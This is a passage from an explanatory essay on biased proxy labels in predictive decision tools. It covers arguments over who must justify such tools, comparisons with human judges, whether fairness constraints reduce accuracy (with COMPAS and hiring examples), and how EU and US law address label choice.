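These remedies all leave some error, and several depend on assumptions that nobody can check. A hospital, court or lender therefore has to decide whether to use a model trained on a label it knows is flawed. Researchers disagree about who should have to justify that decision, what to compare the model with, and whether making it fairer would make it less accurate.

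### A presumption against such models

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that the burden of justification should fall on the developer. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then using that prediction to make a decision about them. They found 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight consequential ones, including COMPAS and Impact Pro.

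Their argument does not depend on any particular theory of legitimacy. Developers describe their tools as accurate, fair and efficient, and the public has accepted the tools on that basis, so a tool that does not live up to these claims fails a minimum condition for legitimacy. A mismatch between the label and the true outcome undermines the first two claims. A tool can predict arrests accurately without predicting crime accurately, and if the mismatch is worse for one race, the tool is also unfair.

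Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of a mismatch in three of the eight tools (COMPAS, Impact Pro and Allegheny County's tool for predicting child maltreatment) and partial or circumstantial evidence in the other five. For example, they list the label for Facebook's suicide-prediction tool as whether someone was assessed to be at high risk, which is a judgement and not an attempted suicide. Social scientists use imperfect proxies too, but mostly to study groups. The same error can do much more harm when a score determines what happens to one person.

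The mismatch is one of seven objections. Others include that people's lives are hard to predict at all and that scores are hard to appeal. Wang and colleagues think that fixing one problem often means giving up something the developer had promised. A proper appeals process, for instance, needs staff, which reduces the savings from automation. They want developers to answer 27 questions before using such a tool. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) also proposes questions, based on the social-science concept of validity, for deciding whether a predictive tool is justified.

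Wang and colleagues accept that nearly every label has a mismatch with the true outcome, so a mismatch cannot be decisive by itself. They also chose eight tools with severe consequences and enough public documentation to criticise, so these may not be typical. In the abstract of their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", but in the abstract of the version published in 2024, they wrote that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms". The later wording is easier to defend, because a company that advertises accurate predictions of crime should have evidence about crime, whatever one thinks of prediction in general.

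How much justification a flawed proxy needs also depends on its use. Wang and colleagues would demand more from governments than from private firms, and more when a decision is severe, affects people who cannot go elsewhere, or imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday so it can advertise to them needs little justification, far less than a court that uses predictions to detain people.

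### The comparison with human decisions

Defenders of predictive models reply that without them people would make these decisions, perhaps with the same prejudices. Human judgement is inconsistent and expensive, and judges and managers need not say what they are trying to achieve. A model has an explicit label that outsiders can examine and a developer can replace. The health risk score supports this argument, because changing its label greatly reduced the bias, while leaving the final decision to doctors and others who had seen the score hardly reduced it.

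Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, describe a study of Virginia judges that offers evidence both for and against using a risk-assessment tool. Among defendants with the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of White defendants, and gave defendants under 23 sentences almost 30% shorter than those of older defendants. The study estimated that following the tool strictly would have sharply reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending, but would also have lengthened young people's sentences relative to those of older defendants. The judges changed their sentencing at first and later relied on the tool less. Because judges are unlikely to simply follow the score, a court considering such a tool should compare judges who have a score with judges who do not.

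A model can also enlarge the differences in its training data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a standard model on the COMPAS dataset. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labelled high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. Some of this increase may come from turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers. If everyone in one group has a 60% chance of a "high risk" label and everyone in another has a 40% chance, a model with a 50% cut-off will flag the whole first group and nobody in the second. Reporting the probabilities would avoid that exaggeration but would leave any bias in the labels.

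Wang and colleagues add that there are alternatives besides human discretion. For many tasks, a simple formula worked out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. A university could hold a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, although a lottery would be unsuitable for bail. A court could help defendants get to their hearings instead of predicting who will miss them. But Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause other serious harm.

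A fair comparison needs the true outcome, or at least a better measure of it than the label. A model trained on arrests may predict arrests better than a judge does, even if the judge is better at predicting crime.

### When the recorded event is what matters

Sometimes the decision-maker wants to predict the recorded event itself, so the proxy label and the true outcome are the same. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs to predict bills, and a sick person who never sees a doctor adds nothing to them. A county planning a jail needs to predict arrests, including wrongful ones. The predictions may still be wrong, but the labels are not biased for these purposes.

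One way to test this defence is to ask whether knowing the true outcome would change the decision. If an insurer learns that a patient with low bills is seriously ill but will keep avoiding doctors, its budget for the year stays the same, but a nurse running a care programme would want to enrol that patient. Cost is therefore a suitable label for budgeting but a poor one for choosing whom to help, and a score built for one purpose needs a new justification when someone uses it for another.

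The defence also works only if the organisation's goal is acceptable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a police force that wants to issue as many speeding tickets as possible, while the public wants safer roads. A model that predicts tickets perfectly would serve the police force's goal but not necessarily the public's.

For budgeting, the insurer also needs only a total, so overestimates for some people can offset underestimates for others. If the insurer uses the same predictions to set premiums, each person bears the error in their own prediction, and even when a prediction is accurate, the insurer may charge someone more because of a past injustice.

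### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Many researchers look for the most accurate model that also satisfies a fairness measure. This requirement leaves fewer models to choose from, so the best remaining model cannot fit the training labels better than the best model chosen without it.

The loss in accuracy can be small. On the COMPAS data, *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports that one method reduced a measure of the gap between groups from 0.24 to 0.13, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%. Accuracy here again means agreement with arrest records, not with reoffending.

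Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. Past assessors recognised all 50 in Group 1 but only 30 in Group 2. An unconstrained model reproduces their labels exactly, so it selects 50 people from Group 1 and 30 from Group 2. A constrained model has to select equally from both groups, so it adds 20 people from Group 2.

| Model | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on true qualifications |
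|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 100% | 90% |
| Constrained, all 20 extra people are qualified | 90% | 100% |
| Constrained, 10 of the 20 are qualified | 90% | 90% |
| Constrained, the 20 are a random choice from the rest of Group 2 | 90% | 86% |

Measured against the records, every constrained model loses the same 10 percentage points of accuracy. The constraint improves true accuracy only if more than half of the extra people are qualified. If the assessors had been right that Group 2 had only 30 qualified applicants, the 10-point loss would be real.

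The apparent loss of performance is therefore an artefact when three conditions hold. The labels must be biased against the group that the constraint helps. The true outcomes must come close to satisfying the constraint, as they do here because each group has 50 qualified applicants. The model must also identify the people whom the records missed, at least more often than not.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that the "equal opportunity" constraint, which requires a model to accept the same share of qualified people in each group, can sometimes remove the effect of the bias completely. Suppose 80% of the people whom the best possible model would accept are qualified, but assessors have labelled 40% of Group 2's qualified people as unqualified. Only 48% (0.8 × 0.6) of the Group 2 members whom that model would accept are then recorded as qualified, so a model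 that minimises errors on these records will reject them all.

Equal opportunity prevents a model from rejecting all the qualified people in Group 2, because it would then have to reject all the qualified people in Group 1 too, which causes many errors if Group 1 is large. The best model still satisfies the constraint on the biased records if the assessors' mistakes were random, because the people they recognised as qualified are then a representative sample of all the qualified people in Group 2.

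The proof assumes that both groups have the same share of qualified people and are equally predictable, that the bias only hides qualified members of Group 2, and that the labels are not too noisy. It also assumes unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* extends the result to more kinds of data, under similar conditions.

Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the idea in simulations. In one, they treated the rearrests in the COMPAS data as the truth, selected cases so that both groups had equal rearrest rates, and then added label bias. Fairer models were less accurate when scored on the biased labels but more accurate when scored on the original ones. In another, they left the rearrest rates unequal. Requiring the models to predict rearrest at equal rates for both groups then reduced accuracy on the original labels when the added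 bias was small and improved it only when the bias was large.

The main experiments assumed these equal rates, and Wick and colleagues say their conclusions may not apply where that assumption is false. They also accused earlier researchers of overlooking label bias when measuring accuracy. In a review published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, a reviewer objected that several earlier papers had explicitly said they were measuring accuracy on imperfect labels.

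*How to be fair?* re-examines these simulations and separates label bias from selection bias. Label bias does not change who is in the data, so a model's gap in selection rates is the same whether the labels are right or wrong. With selection bias, the gap measured on the data can differ from the true gap.

Evidence from real labels is scarce because it requires both a biased label and a better one for the same people. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used a dataset of 856 students with their actual school results and other people's guesses of them. They trained models on the guesses and applied several fairness methods. Fairer models agreed less with the guesses but predicted the actual results better. The methods with the best apparent trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so a developer who relied on the biased labels could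 have chosen the wrong method. This evidence is more persuasive than a simulation, but the dataset is small and the actual results may also be biased.

### The COMPAS errors

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply the same argument to criminal justice. They compared a standard model with one that labels Black and non-Black people high risk at nearly the same rate. They then checked both against the dataset's records of rearrests over the next two years.

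| Type of error | Standard model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Black people labelled high risk but not rearrested | 63 | 2 |
| Other people labelled high risk but not rearrested | 27 | 1 |
| Black people labelled low risk but rearrested | 107 | 250 |
| Other people labelled low risk but rearrested | 124 | 171 |

The constrained model made 103 more errors in total. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the extra errors do not necessarily make the public less safe, because an arrest is not the same as a crime and courts mainly want to prevent violence.

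That is possible, but the figures do not establish it. The constrained model labelled as low risk 190 more people whom the police later arrested. This did the public little harm if most of them were innocent or had only possessed drugs, but real harm if many had committed assaults. Even if the police also missed many White offenders, those unrecorded crimes would not make these arrests wrong. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a constraint can correct too much or too little. The evidence on arrests also suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the offence.

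They describe a similar result for mortgages from an earlier study that Khern-am-nuai co-wrote. A fairness constraint raised the number of Black applicants the model approved from 4,722 to 12,494, but lowered its accuracy for Black applicants by almost 15 percentage points. The label was whether a lender had approved the application, so approving anyone a lender had refused counted as an error. Some of those people would probably have repaid, but the data do not show how many.

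Fairness can also require little or no loss of accuracy for reasons unrelated to biased labels. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research showing that a prediction problem usually has several equally accurate models, some of which treat groups more equally than others. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, notes that researchers have sometimes improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the data they had.

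### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act directly covers the choice of label in "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Developers must state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. A developer who used cost to represent health need would have to say so, giving regulators or customers a specific claim to challenge. The article does not ban weak proxies or require a gold sample.

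These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

American discrimination law mostly starts with the results of a practice. As Cofone and Khern-am-nuai explain, the doctrine of disparate impact covers practices in employment, housing and lending that seem neutral but disadvantage a protected group. An organisation can defend such a practice by showing a valid business need for it. The choice of label affects this defence, because a model that predicts biased appraisals may not serve an employer's need for good workers. Under federal guidelines on employee selection from 1978, employers were to check their measures of job performance for anything that would unfairly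 alter a group's scores.

Federal enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order could not repeal the employment statute, so workers can still sue employers themselves.

A 2024 federal rule on health care prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. It also requires hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This search could miss a tool that predicts cost without using any of these traits, although the general ban would still apply.

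State laws differ in how closely they address labels. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect or to use ZIP codes as a substitute for protected traits, but it does not mention labels. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which legislators postponed before it took effect, came closer to addressing them. As first passed, it required developers of high-risk systems to document how they had checked their data sources for suitability and possible bias. American rules in this area have changed quickly, so developers should check the current text.

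Cofone and Khern-am-nuai want the law to address the label explicitly. They would make a tool's provider show that the outcome variable and data were adequate once someone has proved that the tool produces discriminatory results. Wang and colleagues would require this justification before anyone uses the tool.
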